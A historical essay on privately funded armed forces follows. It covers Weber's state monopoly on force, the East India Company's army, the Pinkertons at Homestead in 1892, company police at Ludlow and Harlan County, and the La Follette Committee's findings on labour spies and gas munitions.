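# Privately funded armies and security forces, from the Pinkertons to Wagner

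## What a private force is and what a buyer needs

A private force is a body of armed people, or of armed machines, that someone other than a state pays for and directs, wholly or in part. The buyer is whoever pays for the force and expects it to obey. This may be a steel company, a landowner, a trading house, a circle of exiles with a rich backer, or a government that prefers hiring a force to recruiting its own. Buyers have used such forces to break strikes, guard mines, hold trade routes and overthrow presidents. The practice is older than the modern state. European rulers bought and sold soldiers openly for several centuries, and governments did not finish closing that market until around 1900. Since then, nearly everyone who has tried to buy armed force has had to deal with a government that believes only governments should control it.

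### The state's monopoly on force

The usual starting point is the German sociologist Max Weber's definition of a state. In *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture at Munich University, Weber (1919) defined a state as the community that successfully claims "the monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" within a territory. He argued that a state has to be defined by its means rather than its aims, because states have taken on almost every task there is.

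The word "successfully" matters in Weber's definition because many governments claim the monopoly but cannot enforce it in their own remote areas. Weber added that other institutions and individuals may use force as far as the state permits it, so a bank guard with a licensed pistol is consistent with the monopoly. A mine owner whose gunmen the local police have orders to ignore is a harder case, because the permission is unwritten.

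Weber also described how states reached this position. A feudal vassal brought his own equipment and provisions to his lord's war, so the lord depended on the vassal's good faith. Princes gradually took the means of war away from vassals, until no official owned the weapons he handled. A private force partly reverses this change, because it puts armed men back under someone with his own money.

Private forces come in several kinds, and the labels overlap. A mercenary is someone who fights for pay in a conflict he has no tie to as a citizen, like the Savoyard Benoît de Boigne, who fought for Indian rulers in the eighteenth century. The legal definition is much narrower. A private military company is a firm that sells armed or military services under contract, as the American firm Blackwater did in Iraq. *Men with Guns* (2010), a law review article, argues that such companies fall outside the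 treaty definitions of a mercenary. Company police are armed guards who work for a firm and hold police powers, or act as if they did. The state commissioned Pennsylvania's Coal and Iron Police, for example, but mine owners paid them. A paramilitary is an organised armed group outside the regular army and police, often one that part of the state tolerates or helps. One example is the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, which fought left-wing guerrillas around 2000.

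### Five things a buyer needs

Weber thought that anyone who rules by force needs a staff that obeys and a stock of material goods, including money, buildings, war material, vehicles and horses. For a private buyer, it helps to divide these needs into money, people, weapons and obedience, and to add permission, which a state can grant itself.

Military spending can take up a large share of a commercial budget. *Mercenaries, Pirates, and Sovereigns* (Thomson, 1994), a history of violence by private actors across borders, gives the example of Dutch merchants who sailed to the East Indies and had described themselves as peaceful traders. Before they merged into one company in 1602, they spent 30 percent of their voyage budgets on military items. Afterwards the share rose to 50, 60 and even 70 percent. Forts on the main islands of the Moluccas, in what is now Indonesia, cost 1.72 million florins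 between 1605 and 1612, almost a third of the new company's starting capital.

Recruiting soldiers is a separate task. The Hudson's Bay Company, which bought furs in northern Canada, had forts and a royal charter that allowed it armies and navies, but it had no soldiers. The garrison at one of its forts consisted of men who had signed on as tailors, masons, blacksmiths and labourers, and the company seems to have worried more about its liability for their injuries than about teaching them to fight. A buyer with money can usually find someone to sell it weapons, but a government can still stop the shipment. The English East India Company's charter of 1661 expressly allowed it to export munitions from England, which suggests that it could not take this permission for granted.

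Permission can be a law, a licence or tacit approval. Tacit approval is easy to get but dangerous to rely on. The English adventurer Walter Raleigh went on raiding Spanish America after the Crown had made peace with Spain, assuming the king would tolerate it. The king did not, and Raleigh was beheaded in 1618.

Finally, a buyer needs the force to obey. Welsch (2022), in *The Company That Lived-and Died-by the Sword*, describes Madar Khan, an Indian officer in the East India Company's army. In 1797 the European commander of his garrison imprisoned a local holy man. Madar Khan thought this unjust and concluded that he owed his employer nothing more. He persuaded several dozen soldiers to leave with him for the neighbouring state of Hyderabad, where he got better pay and a promotion. The Company later forced Hyderabad to hand him over and executed him. His pay had kept him in the ranks only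 as long as he accepted the terms. Economists call the general difficulty the principal-agent problem, in which the payer and the hired man want different things and the payer cannot watch him all the time.

Money goes a long way towards getting people and weapons, but it does much less to secure permission or obedience. A government can withdraw permission overnight, and obedience matters most when a soldier has reason to reconsider. For any private force, from the guards at the Homestead steel strike of 1892 to the Russian company Wagner in 2023, a useful question is which of the five things a buyer needs its buyer lacked.

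### Who pays, who commands and who benefits

The person who pays for a private force is often not the person who commands it or the person who profits from it, though newspapers write of a rich man's "private army" as if one person did all three. Thomson makes a related distinction between whoever decides how a force is used and whoever owns the men and the weapons. Her clearest example is the privateer, a warship owned by investors and commissioned by a government to attack enemy shipping. The state chose the enemy, and the state and the investors often divided what the crew captured.

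Even the payer can be hard to identify. Queen Elizabeth and private backers both put up money for Francis Drake's raids on Spanish America in the sixteenth century, and the plunder of Peru repaid them 47 to 1. The Dutch East India Company was about as close to purely private as trading companies came, yet it drew a subsidy from the national treasury for its war against Spain and Portugal. The British public paid for Royal Navy patrols in Indian waters that seized the ships of the East India Company's competitors, and the naval captains and the Company shared the proceeds.

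"Privately funded" is thus often only partly true. A government can contribute ships, grant a monopoly or the right to collect taxes, or lend trained men, and hardly any of this will look like public spending. It may also have good reason to hide its share. When English investors were planning the colony of Virginia in the early 1600s, James I's advisers pointed out that a private company would let the king call the venture "but the attempt of private gentlemen" if Spain complained or it failed. He could still claim the gains if it succeeded, since the gentlemen were his subjects. Thomson treats this as the beginning of plausible deniability, and it is a reason to be suspicious whenever an official insists that a force is purely private.

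### When soldiers were for sale

A feudal knight owed his lord about forty days of service a year and had no duty to fight abroad. A ruler who wanted to fight a long or distant war therefore had to hire soldiers, and between about 1300 and 1450 mercenary bands found plenty of work across Europe. Employers in Italy hired foreigners at first, but after a battle at Marino in 1379 they increasingly hired Italian contractors. These were the condottieri, named after the condotta, the contract that fixed their pay and length of service. Some of them became dukes, and some men who were already dukes took up contracting.

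A hired army strong enough to conquer territory for its employer could also seize it for itself. The Grand Catalan Company, a force of about 6,500 men, served the duke of Athens, then turned on him in 1311 and held its own state for 63 years. In 1445 Charles VII of France began to bring foreign mercenaries under control by absorbing them into a standing army. Rulers continued to hire foreign soldiers, who at times made up half of the Prussian army and a third of the French army in the eighteenth century. Small German states leased out whole regiments, and the ruler of one, Hesse-Cassel, called his troops "our Peru", meaning a source of riches.

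The English East India Company's army was far larger than any force a condottiere commanded. Merchants founded the Company in 1600 to trade in Asia. Phillips and Sharman, in *Outsourcing Empire*, call it a company-state, meaning a firm that traded for profit under a charter with powers of war, peace and government. Its first troops were a handful of guards at its trading posts, according to the National Army Museum's *Armies of the East India Company*. The army began to grow in the 1740s, when the rivalry between Britain and France spread to India. By 1805 the Company had more than 150,000 soldiers, according to Welsch's *The Company's Sword* (2022), and its army was larger than the British Army. The vast majority were sepoys, the term for Indian soldiers in its service.

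The encyclopedia article *Indian Army* gives the growth of each of the Company's three regional armies, in Bengal, Madras and Bombay. Its figures add up to 18,230 men in 1763 and 154,500 in 1805, which agrees well with Welsch's total. Many accounts give a figure of 250,000, which the National Army Museum dates to the early nineteenth century, but it belongs later. A table on the Victorian Web, from a work of the 1850s, puts the Company's forces at 249,399 in 1845, of whom 235,684 were Indian.

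At first, the Company paid for its army from trade. In 1765, after a military victory, it obtained from the Mughal emperor the right to collect taxes in Bengal, India's richest province. Cartwright explains in *The Armies of the East India Company* that both trade and land taxes supported the army from then on. Roy (2011) finds in *The hybrid military establishment of the East India Company in South Asia* that the region's own manpower, animals and economic resources were crucial to the Company's military success. Indian cultivators thus paid a good part of the cost of the most powerful army in India, which shareholders in London owned. The Company also usually paid for the regular British regiments that the Crown lent it.

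The Company had money, men, weapons and a charter, but it could not rely on its army to obey, starting with the officers. British officers in Madras helped to overthrow their civilian governor in 1776. In 1796 a mutiny by officers across India forced the Company and the British government to drop an army reform that had been decades in the making. In 1809 more than 90 percent of the European officers in the Company's southern territories rebelled over threats to their perquisites. The governor, George Barlow, appealed over their heads to the sepoys, but he lost his post. Welsch argues that the officers exploited the fear of a sepoy revolt by presenting themselves as the only people who could prevent one. In 1857 the sepoys of northern India did revolt, and the Company lost its charter as a result. After a bloody war the British government abolished Company rule and took over what remained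 of the Company's armies.

### How states closed the market

By then the wider trade in force was dying out too. In Thomson's account, rulers had created it because they were short of revenue and private violence gave them fleets and colonies they could not otherwise afford. But nobody worked out how to control it. Strict rules reduced the profits that made privateers and companies willing to take risks, while loose rules let them do as they pleased. Privateering led to organised piracy, mercenaries risked drawing their home countries into other people's wars, and trading companies fought one another and occasionally their own governments.

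Over the nineteenth century states gave up these practices one by one. The Declaration of Paris of 1856 abolished privateering among the countries that signed it. Governments restricted service in foreign armies and suppressed the filibusters, private expeditions, many from the United States, that set out to invade other countries. Trading companies with their own armies had disappeared by about 1870. Each ban grew out of particular quarrels in which one government felt threatened by what another's subjects were doing. Thomson insists that nobody planned the overall result and that no dominant power dictated it. The quarrels created a new expectation that a state would answer for violence that started on its territory and could no longer excuse an expedition by calling it private.

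Thomson's argument is persuasive for filibusters and mercenaries. It is less obviously right about privateers, where economics offers a rival explanation: navies grew large enough to protect merchant ships, trade monopolies gave way to freer commerce, and plunder stopped making sense as a business. The East India Company is also an awkward fit, since the immediate cause of its fall was a revolt by its own soldiers, not a complaint from a foreign power. Thomson does acknowledge that each practice ended in its own way.

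The international market for private force closed around 1900, but governments could still let employers hire armed men within their own borders. In the United States in the 1890s, a steel company could hire them by the day from a detective agency.

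## Guards hired by the day: the Pinkertons and the Homestead strike of 1892

Allan Pinkerton, a Scottish immigrant, founded the best-known of these agencies, the Pinkerton National Detective Agency, in Chicago around 1850. He became famous for catching criminals, then found that banks and warehouses would also pay him for uniformed watchmen. By 1892 his sons ran the business, William from Chicago and Robert from New York, and it had branches in five other cities.

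### What the agency sold

An advertisement from the period, reprinted in History Matters' *Spies for Hire*, offered uniformed men "by the day, week, or month" to anyone who had to deal with crowds or striking employees. It listed coal companies, ironworks and lumber merchants among the past clients who had used the guards during strikes. The guards also policed racecourses, a beach at Coney Island and the Illinois State Fair.

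The agency also hired out detectives to work undercover among an employer's workers and report whether they were joining a union. The advertisement urged employers to find the "ringleaders" before a strike began. If workers went on strike anyway, the guards could protect strikebreakers, the replacements an employer brought in to keep production going. According to History Matters, the agency worked for management in 70 labour disputes during the 1880s.

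Guards cost little compared with a long strike. According to Burgoyne's *Homestead* (1893), a history of the 1892 dispute, a strike on the New York Central railway cost the company $2 million, while the Pinkerton bill came to about $15,000. During that strike, on 17 August 1890, Pinkerton guards shot five people dead. New York's legislature then passed a law against the agency's guards.

When the agency needed many men at once, it advertised in newspapers for able-bodied men of courage, without naming the client. In New York, applicants went to a building on lower Broadway where the agency kept rifles, revolvers, clubs and uniforms. It preferred former soldiers and policemen. If more suitable men applied than it needed, it wrote down the addresses of the rest and told them to be ready for another call.

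Those addresses seem to be the source of a claim that writers still repeat, that the Pinkertons outnumbered the US Army. Burgoyne made the comparison in 1893, using what are now the usual figures of 2,000 active agents and 30,000 reserves. The army had roughly 27,000 men at the time, so the claim holds only if everyone on the reserve list counts as a soldier, and most of them were probably people who had once answered an advertisement.

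Even 2,000 looks too high for the agency's staff. Robert Pinkerton told a committee of the House of Representatives in July 1892 that the firm had never employed more than several hundred people at one time, and that it owned about 250 rifles. He had a motive to make the agency look small, since some congressmen were calling it a private standing army, but events at Homestead support his account. The agency had ten days' notice of an order for 300 guards. By one guard's estimate, it sent about 40 of its regular men and hired temporary recruits to make up the rest. Some years later its Denver office had only about 30 detectives. The evidence suggests that the firm had several hundred staff and a long list of men it could contact for temporary work.

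### Frick's order

The Homestead steelworks stood on the Monongahela River, eight miles from Pittsburgh, and employed about 3,800 people. Andrew Carnegie was the main owner, but he was in Scotland in the summer of 1892 and had left Henry Clay Frick in charge. Frick had already broken strikes in the coke fields south of Pittsburgh, using Pinkertons, company police and the state militia.

The Amalgamated Association of Iron and Steel Workers had only 325 members at Homestead, nearly all of them skilled men, but it negotiated pay for most of the workforce. Its contract was due to expire on 30 June. Skilled men's wages rose and fell with the price of steel, down to a fixed minimum, and the company wanted to lower that minimum by about 15 percent. The Battle of Homestead Foundation's *The Battle of Homestead Strike* argues that the underlying dispute was over whether the company would recognise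 a union at all. This seems right, because once talks failed the company announced that it would never deal with the union again.

Frick put a twelve-foot board fence around the works, with barbed wire on top and loopholes at shoulder height. On 25 June, before anyone had stopped work, he wrote to Robert Pinkerton asking for 300 guards. They were to gather at Ashtabula, Ohio, by the morning of 5 July, continue by train and boat, and land inside the fence so that the mill could restart on 6 July. He asked for absolute secrecy. The company began shutting the mill on 28 June and had discharged the entire workforce by 2 July. Burgoyne insisted that the dispute was a lockout, not a strike.

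The price was five dollars per man per day, which was almost certainly the agency's fee rather than the guard's wage. Burgoyne called it "pay", but in the same sentence he described it as the rate agreed for the job, and American Heritage's *Battle At Homestead* gives it as a term of Frick's contract with the Pinkerton brothers. The guards would have received less, since the agency had to cover its costs and make a profit from it. Frick's bill came to $1,500 a day, about an eighth of the company's average daily profit in 1891. An unskilled labourer at Homestead, at fourteen cents an hour, made $1.68 for a twelve-hour shift.

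Frick could easily afford the men, but he also needed permission to use them. A Pinkerton guard was an armed private citizen with no police powers unless a sheriff deputised him. Frick's lawyers told the county sheriff, William McCleary, that the guards were coming and asked him to deputise them all. Burgoyne thought that Frick also wanted to make the county liable for whatever the guards did.

Accounts of the sheriff's answer later conflicted. Frick testified that McCleary had agreed. McCleary said he had refused to swear anyone in until the guards were inside the mill, and had kept the right to decide then. *The Homestead Riot*, a newspaper report, described Robert Pinkerton's testimony to a Senate hearing that he would not have sent the men without an assurance that the sheriff would deputise them at the first sign of trouble. *Were Not Sworn*, another newspaper report, gave the company's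 position that the guards had travelled with the sheriff's full knowledge and approval. None of them produced a written promise. The sheriff sent a deputy, Colonel Joseph Gray, with the expedition, apparently without telling him to swear anyone in.

Meanwhile the workers had taken control of the town. Unskilled men who had never belonged to the union voted to support it, which surprised Frick. A committee led by Hugh O'Donnell, a young steelworker, closed the saloons, watched the railway stations and patrolled the river in small boats. When McCleary visited on 5 July with a dozen men, the workers politely showed him that nobody was damaging the mill and escorted him back to his train.

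### What the recruits knew

The agency gathered 316 men in New York and Chicago. Many were unemployed, some were students earning money over the summer, and a few were criminals on the run. The head of the Chicago office told his recruits that they would be watching a corporation's property, but would not say where. People might call them names or throw "a few brickbats", he said, but that was no reason to shoot.

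A Senate committee later investigated the private use of armed men and published its findings in February 1893 as the *Report of Mr. Gallinger, from the Select Committee*. Its witnesses included John Holway, a 23-year-old medical student who had signed up in Chicago. *Pinkertons Defeated at Homestead*, in Reading the American Past, prints an extract from his testimony, in which he described detectives standing at the doors of the railway carriages to stop anyone leaving. He said the recruits were "kind of prisoners". He also said the agency had hired most of them as watchmen and told them nothing else.

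The Pinkertons denied this. The Deseret Weekly's *The Pinkerton Side* reports Robert Pinkerton's testimony to the House committee that all the men knew what the job was and were free to refuse it. Holway's version is easier to believe, because Frick had asked for secrecy, and an agency that told 300 strangers their destination could hardly have kept it. Some recruits did guess where they were going, because the newspapers were full of news about Homestead, but by then they were on a guarded train.

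The rifles travelled in unmarked crates so that the recruits would not cross the state line as an armed body. Near Pittsburgh the men boarded two covered barges. One had bunks for the whole force, and the other had a kitchen, a dining hall and twenty waiters. Anyone who asked was told, falsely, that the men were labourers for a dam.

### The battle of 6 July

A union lookout on a Pittsburgh bridge saw the barges in the early hours and telegraphed a warning. When the tugboat *Little Bill* pushed them onto the beach below the mill at about dawn, thousands of people were waiting. Some carried rifles and pistols, others stones and clubs. The crowd had knocked down the part of Frick's fence that ran to the water.

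On the way up the river, people on the bank had fired at the tug, and the officers had begun handing out rifles. Several recruits refused them, saying they had signed up for guard duty. Charles Nordrum, the second-in-command, asked Gray to deputise the men immediately. Gray answered there would be time for that once they were inside the mill.

The commander, Frederick Heinde, then led a party onto the gangplank. A steelworker lay down across it, and in the struggle somebody fired. A Pinkerton captain testified that the man on the plank shot Heinde with a revolver. A lawyer for the steelworkers suggested that a guard had shot the man first. Burgoyne thought nobody could establish who fired first. Both sides fired for a few minutes, hitting Heinde twice, killing or fatally wounding other guards, and wounding some thirty people on the bank. The *Little Bill* took Heinde, the other wounded and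 Gray downriver, leaving the guards aground on the barges.

Nordrum planned to charge up the hill, and Holway waited for him to come back and lead the attack. In the other barge, Holway had seen about 150 of the New York men hiding in their bunks and under mattresses. After half an hour without orders, he decided to look after his own life. He told the senators that if anyone had objected, he would have said he no longer intended to work for the agency. Only the regular detectives and a few others kept fighting.

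The steelworkers spent the rest of the day trying to destroy the barges. They threw dynamite, pumped oil onto the river and tried to light it, floated a burning raft downstream, and rolled a blazing rail car toward the beach. None of it worked very well. A cannon shot tore a hole in the roof of one barge, and a later shot missed and killed a steelworker, Silas Wain. When the *Little Bill* returned around midday, gunfire drove it away. By late afternoon the guards had voted almost unanimously to surrender, and O'Donnell promised them safety.

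He could not keep the promise. As the guards walked from the river to the town theatre, men, women and children beat them with clubs, stones and fists. A crowd chased Holway for half a mile and was kicking him on the ground when armed strikers drove it off. After midnight a special train took the guards to Pittsburgh.

Congressmen later asked why such a large force had done so badly, and their chairman suggested to Robert Pinkerton that fifty good soldiers could have scattered the crowd. Pinkerton replied that his men could have taken the mill that morning but would have had to kill women and children. A few of the regulars may have felt that way, but Holway described most of the recruits as too frightened to attack anyone.

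### Counting the dead

American Heritage reports that about nine strikers and seven Pinkertons died and about forty strikers and twenty Pinkertons were shot. A Pennsylvania history site's note on the print *Great Battle of Homestead* gives 12 deaths. The Battle of Homestead Foundation says nobody will ever know the exact number.

Early reports do little to settle the death toll. The Heppner Gazette's *Pinkerton Men Besieged*, a dispatch sent during the fighting, gave a combined figure of "between a dozen and twenty" for the dead, dying and wounded. Wounded men kept dying for weeks, so the total depends on when the counting stopped. It also depends on whether battle deaths include a guard who probably drowned while swimming away and another who killed himself.

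Both sides also had reasons to dispute how the guards died. The Pinkerton brothers said that strikers murdered two wounded men after the surrender, one of them a guard named Connors. Burgoyne placed Connors's death hours earlier, during the bombardment, and the Foundation says that the beatings killed nobody. A total of about sixteen deaths is reasonable for the day and its direct consequences. American Heritage's figure of 35 also covers later violence, up to November.

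### The militia and the end of the strike

Sheriff McCleary had been asking the governor of Pennsylvania, Robert Pattison, for troops since before the battle. Pattison kept replying that the county must first use every means of its own, and on 6 July he asked how many deputies McCleary had sworn in. McCleary had sworn in none, because nobody would serve. Pattison was a Democrat, while Carnegie and Frick were prominent Republicans, and the strikers hoped he would stay out of the dispute.

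On 12 July the first state troops arrived and took over the town without resistance. The company began hiring replacements within days. Later that month the steamer *Tide* landed 52 carpenters and other workers at the mill, and *The Deseret Weekly* reported no incident. The *Tide* had set out with one of the Pinkerton barges on the night of 5 July but had broken down on the way.

The strikers held out until November, when those who remained voted narrowly to give up. Prosecutors had charged more than a hundred of them over the guards' deaths, but juries acquitted everyone who stood trial. The company took most of the workforce back on its own terms. It refused to rehire the leaders, and the rest of the industry blacklisted them. Average pay per ton fell by about half, and Carnegie's profits for 1892 were almost the same as the year before.

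Frick thus got everything he had wanted from the Pinkertons, but he got it from soldiers paid by Pennsylvania's taxpayers. The Pinkertons arguably succeeded all the same, because without a battle Pattison might have gone on ignoring the sheriff's telegrams, and the workers might have held the town until the company gave in. Burgoyne suspected that even then the company expected the militia to come sooner if things went badly. When the union's president asked for a conference to stop the shooting, the company refused and said that the sheriff could call for troops if he wanted them.

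The battle probably helped to bring the troops, but it is much harder to believe that Frick planned it for that purpose. He had fitted out the barges for a long stay, with twenty waiters, hidden the men's destination and landed them at an hour when he hoped the strikers would be asleep. This suggests that he expected to get them inside the fence. He also could not count on Governor Pattison to send troops, since Pattison waited for days after the guards had gone. The company's refusal to negotiate during the battle shows that it was willing to benefit from a disaster, but not that it had arranged one.

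If the Pinkertons' service was provoking the state, the agency could not control that service or easily sell it again. Pennsylvania soon banned bringing in armed guards from other states, and in 1893 Congress restricted the federal government's own use of the agency. American Heritage credits the state laws and some soul-searching inside the firm with ending the Pinkertons' business as an army for hire, though their spies kept working among the steelworkers. Employers in Pennsylvania could still keep their own armed men, such as the Coal and Iron Police. One of the Pinkertons on the barges had recently spent six months in that force at Carnegie's other big mill, across the river in Braddock.

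## Company police and company arsenals: what the La Follette Committee found

The Pinkertons at Homestead were strangers brought in for one emergency, and they had no legal authority when they arrived. A company that kept its own guards all year could have men who knew the town and had legal authority. They could turn away organisers, watch meetings and evict families from company houses, and so stop a union long before it was strong enough to strike. Their wages were a permanent cost, but a mine owner who also owned the houses, the shop and the road had plenty of work for them between strikes.

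Pennsylvania made such forces legal in the 1860s, first for railways and then for collieries and ironworks. Companies chose the men for the Coal and Iron Police, and the governor commissioned them, which gave them the police powers that Frick's lawyers had tried to get from Sheriff McCleary. The governor could also cancel a commission. In 1929 members of the force beat a miner named John Barkoski to death. Governor Gifford Pinchot ended the commissions two years later, and the legislature abolished the system in 1935.

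Elsewhere employers had to find friendly officials county by county. In southern West Virginia many coal companies used the Baldwin-Felts Detective Agency, which kept guards at the mines both during and between strikes. Others paid deputy sheriffs, a practice Lane's *Civil War in West Virginia* (1921) covers in two chapters. Guards faced more danger where local officials were hostile. In May 1920 Baldwin-Felts men evicted miners' families at Matewan, where the police chief, Sid Hatfield, sided with the union. Seven of the detectives, two miners and the mayor died in the gunfight that followed. Baldwin-Felts men shot Hatfield dead outside a courthouse the next year.

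### Ludlow, 1914

In Colorado, company guards and state troops became almost indistinguishable. Miners struck in September 1913 against the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, which the Rockefeller family controlled, and against neighbouring companies. The companies evicted the miners and their families, who moved into tent camps, the largest of them at Ludlow. The governor sent the National Guard, the state's militia, but by spring Colorado was short of money and had withdrawn most of the troops. Many of the militiamen who remained were mine guards and other company employees in state uniform. On 20 April 1914, militiamen fought the strikers at Ludlow for most of the day, and the camp burned. Two women and eleven children suffocated in a pit under one of the tents.

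The state owed the militia's wages and borrowed to meet them, and Denver bankers who sided with the operators helped raise the money, so the common claim that the Rockefellers paid the militia is too simple. But federal investigators concluded that the men still in the field by April depended on the coal companies for their living, which matters more than who formally paid them.

### A committee with subpoenas and glue

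The fullest evidence on company forces comes from a Senate inquiry that began in 1936. In 1935, Congress had passed the National Labor Relations Act, or Wagner Act, which gave most private-sector workers a legal right to organise and created a board to enforce it. Officials at the board found employers spying on unions and arming against them, and the officials' supporters in the Senate wanted a public investigation. Robert La Follette Jr., a Progressive from Wisconsin, chaired the inquiry. Miller, in the encyclopedia article *La Follette Civil Liberties Committee*, calls it the most extensive inquiry Congress ever held into violations of civil liberties. It first concentrated on labour spies, strikebreakers, private police and munitions.

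The committee could compel witnesses to testify and companies to hand over papers. Most of the detective agencies it subpoenaed, including the Pinkertons, tried to destroy their records first. Feigenbaum (2017), in *Tear Gas*, describes investigators going through rubbish and ashes and gluing shredded sales files back together. By July 1937 they had taken testimony from 333 witnesses. Investigators could not always recover what was lost. In a passage of its report that appears in Who Built America?'s *Congress Investigates the 1934 San Francisco Strike*, the committee complained that San Francisco's main employers' association had destroyed too many records for a full account of its activities.

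Miller notes that the committee's staff were mostly pro-labour and inclined to blame business for industrial conflict, so their conclusions about who started a fight may be biased. This matters less for their figures, many of which came from the companies' and agencies' own accounts. Missing records would tend to make the totals too low.

### More money for spies than for gas

The committee counted 3,871 labour spies between 1933 and 1937. The Pinkertons alone had 1,228 operatives, 55 of them inside the United Auto Workers. General Motors reported spending $839,764 on detective services from 1934 to 1936, even though its labour relations director had tried to remove the evidence. The entire Senate inquiry cost about $200,000 over four years, according to Time's *Smothered in Aliens*.

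Spies seem to have been worth what companies paid for them. In 1934 a federation of unions at General Motors had 26,000 members and several spies on its executive board. Two years later it had 120 members. Organising workers is hard when the employer gets the membership list, though a lost strike or weak leadership can also wreck a union.

Employers had a principal-agent problem here too, because the people they paid to protect them from trouble could easily end up causing it. A spy who reported that all was quiet risked losing his job, and the committee found that spies urged workers to strike and stirred up hotheads. Former strikebreakers described provoking violence so that the strikers would be blamed.

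Companies spent less on weapons than on detectives. According to Feigenbaum, the committee found that companies and police departments together spent just over $1.25 million on tear gas and "sickening" gas, which causes nausea, between 1933 and 1937, with most purchases made during strikes or in anticipation of them. General Motors alone spent about two-thirds of that national total on detectives, over a shorter period.

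Gas appealed to employers because it could scatter a crowd without causing deaths that newspapers could photograph. It was more dangerous than the advertising suggested. In 1927 the US Army tested a Lake Erie Chemical Company shell designed to be fired directly into rioters' faces, and found that it would cause serious injury at under 20 feet. Salesmen followed the news for signs of labour trouble. John Young, the president of a rival firm, Federal Laboratories, appeared in 1934 before a separate Senate inquiry into the arms trade and admitted that nobody had ever sold gas to strikers. Time's *Men of Arms (Cont'd)* reports that he brought the senators a wooden model of a submachine gun, two sample gas bombs and a packet of sickening-gas crystals.

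Republic Steel was the largest buyer of gas munitions the La Follette Committee found, at about $80,000, followed by United States Steel at about $62,000. No police department appears to have bought as much as Republic. The company also owned some 550 revolvers, 245 shotguns and 60 rifles. Its neighbour Youngstown Sheet and Tube had fewer shotguns but around 370 rifles and eight machine guns.

Companies and police cannot be compared cleanly, though, because weapons moved between them. The Last Great Strike's *This Month in History* (2016) records that in May 1937 Republic shipped more than $16,000 worth of munitions, mainly gas weapons, to the sheriff of Mahoning County, Ohio, which includes Youngstown. By 5 May the sheriff had also sworn in 214 deputies, of whom 171 were on the payroll of one of the two steel companies. Over the next three weeks he added 168 more of their employees, so nearly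 nine in ten of his new deputies worked for companies that were about to face a strike.

### Harlan County

*Violations of free speech and rights of labor* (La Follette, 1939), the committee's report on private police, used two main examples, Harlan County in eastern Kentucky and Republic Steel. In an article on the Social Welfare History Project's website, the novelist John Dos Passos wrote that production in Harlan, a new coalfield, took off during the First World War, the county's population grew three- or fourfold, and around 1917 about 90 percent of the miners belonged to the United Mine Workers. By 1931 the boom was over and the operators were determined to keep the union out.

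Mine owners obtained police powers for their guards through the sheriff's office. An owner put forward a man, the sheriff swore him in as a deputy, and the company paid him. The county got a larger police force for almost nothing, and the company got a guard who could arrest people on public roads, where it had no rights as a landowner. Organisers had to use those roads to reach the miners.

Johnson (1931), in *Legal Terror in Kentucky*, reported that Sheriff J. H. Blair had told his deputised gunmen to "shoot to kill". Johnson wrote in a labour magazine and openly sided with the miners, so his report alone does not establish what Blair said. However, the committee's later evidence supports his description of the arrangement. Blair's successor, Theodore Middleton, appointed hundreds of deputies in about three years. The coal companies paid nearly all of them, and dozens had criminal convictions.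 In February 1937 gunmen fired into the home of a union organiser, Marshall Musick, and killed his teenage son Bennett. The committee's hearings that April fill three volumes of the Senate Committee on Education and Labor's *Violations of free speech and rights of labor* (1937).

The operators had bought the local government's permission, which was enough until the state and federal governments intervened. Time reported that the union took a complaint against one of the mines to the labour board, and in 1938 a federal appeals court upheld the board's order against the company. Kentucky stopped private employers from paying deputy sheriffs. The Justice Department prosecuted coal companies, their managers and deputies for conspiring against the miners' rights. The jury could not agree on a verdict, but the operators signed a contract with the union that summer.

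### Republic Steel and Memorial Day

In March 1937 United States Steel, the industry's biggest company, signed a contract with the steelworkers' new organising committee, and Jones & Laughlin followed about six weeks later. According to OhioPix's *Little Steel Strike Men with Weapons Photographs*, the union then turned to the smaller producers known as Little Steel, including Republic, Inland and Youngstown Sheet and Tube. Talks failed, and a strike began in late May. Republic's chairman, Tom Girdler, kept several mills running with workers who stayed inside.

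On 30 May, Memorial Day, strikers and their families marched across a field towards Republic's plant in South Chicago. A line of police stopped them. After a few minutes of argument the police opened fire, then chased the crowd with clubs. Ten strikers died and more than a hundred people were hurt. Miller describes a clash between strikers and a combination of police and company detectives, but Chicago city police did the shooting.

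A Paramount cameraman had filmed the shooting. The committee obtained the newsreel and showed it at a public hearing, and its report found that none of the ten dead had a fatal wound from the front. Seven had been shot in the back while running or turned away, and the other three had been shot in the side. Seldes, a press critic who attacked the newspapers' coverage in *You Can't Do That!*, thought the reporters at the scene had been among the best witnesses, even though many of their papers blamed the marchers.

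Republic's part was less direct. The committee found that the company had fed police inside the plant and supplied some of their equipment. Nobody has shown that Girdler ordered the shooting, but the police were useful to him even without his command. Republic was the largest private buyer of gas in the country, yet city police were responsible for its bloodiest day. Public forces also helped to decide the strike in Ohio. Two more strikers died in Youngstown in June. A photograph in The Vindicator's *Little Steel Strike* shows a National Guard machine-gun crew protecting the entrance to Republic's plant in Warren on 24 June. The strike collapsed that summer, and as at Homestead, taxpayers had paid for much of the force that broke it.

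Ford's Service Department combined plant guards, informers and hired toughs. Its head, Harry Bennett, was a former boxer who answered to Henry Ford personally. Four days before the Chicago shootings, his men beat Walter Reuther and other union organisers on a footbridge outside the River Rouge plant near Detroit. They also went after the photographers, but one picture got out, and newspapers across the country printed it. Ford did not recognise the union until 1941, when a strike shut the Rouge. Henry Ford's grandson dismissed Bennett in 1945.

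### What ended the system

La Follette and his committee colleague Elbert Thomas proposed a bill to ban labour spying, professional strikebreaking, and the private possession of weapons such as machine guns, sawn-off shotguns and gas bombs. The bill would also have banned armed private guards outside company property, but it would have let companies keep them on their own premises.

The bill reached the Senate floor in 1940, when, as Time put it, Congress had "no eyes nor ears for anything but Defense". Senator Robert Reynolds of North Carolina added a 10 percent limit on foreign employees in any interstate business, and then a ban on employing Communists or members of Nazi organisations, with up to five years in prison for the employer. The Senate passed the amended bill, but it never became law. According to *From Labor Rights to the Right to Work* (2022), the wider opposition came from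 manufacturers and an anticommunist alliance of Republicans and southern Democrats, who recast union power and an expanding state as the real threats to liberty. The 1936 Byrnes Act was a separate and much narrower measure that dealt with moving strikebreakers across state lines.

Publicity worked fastest on firms that had a reputation to lose. The Pinkertons gave up labour spying in 1937, during the hearings. Publicity had much less effect on Girdler, who won his strike weeks after the newsreel had made his company notorious. Union strength clearly mattered too. United States Steel settled in March 1937, before the Supreme Court upheld the Wagner Act and before the deaths in South Chicago, probably because a long strike would have cost it more than a contract.

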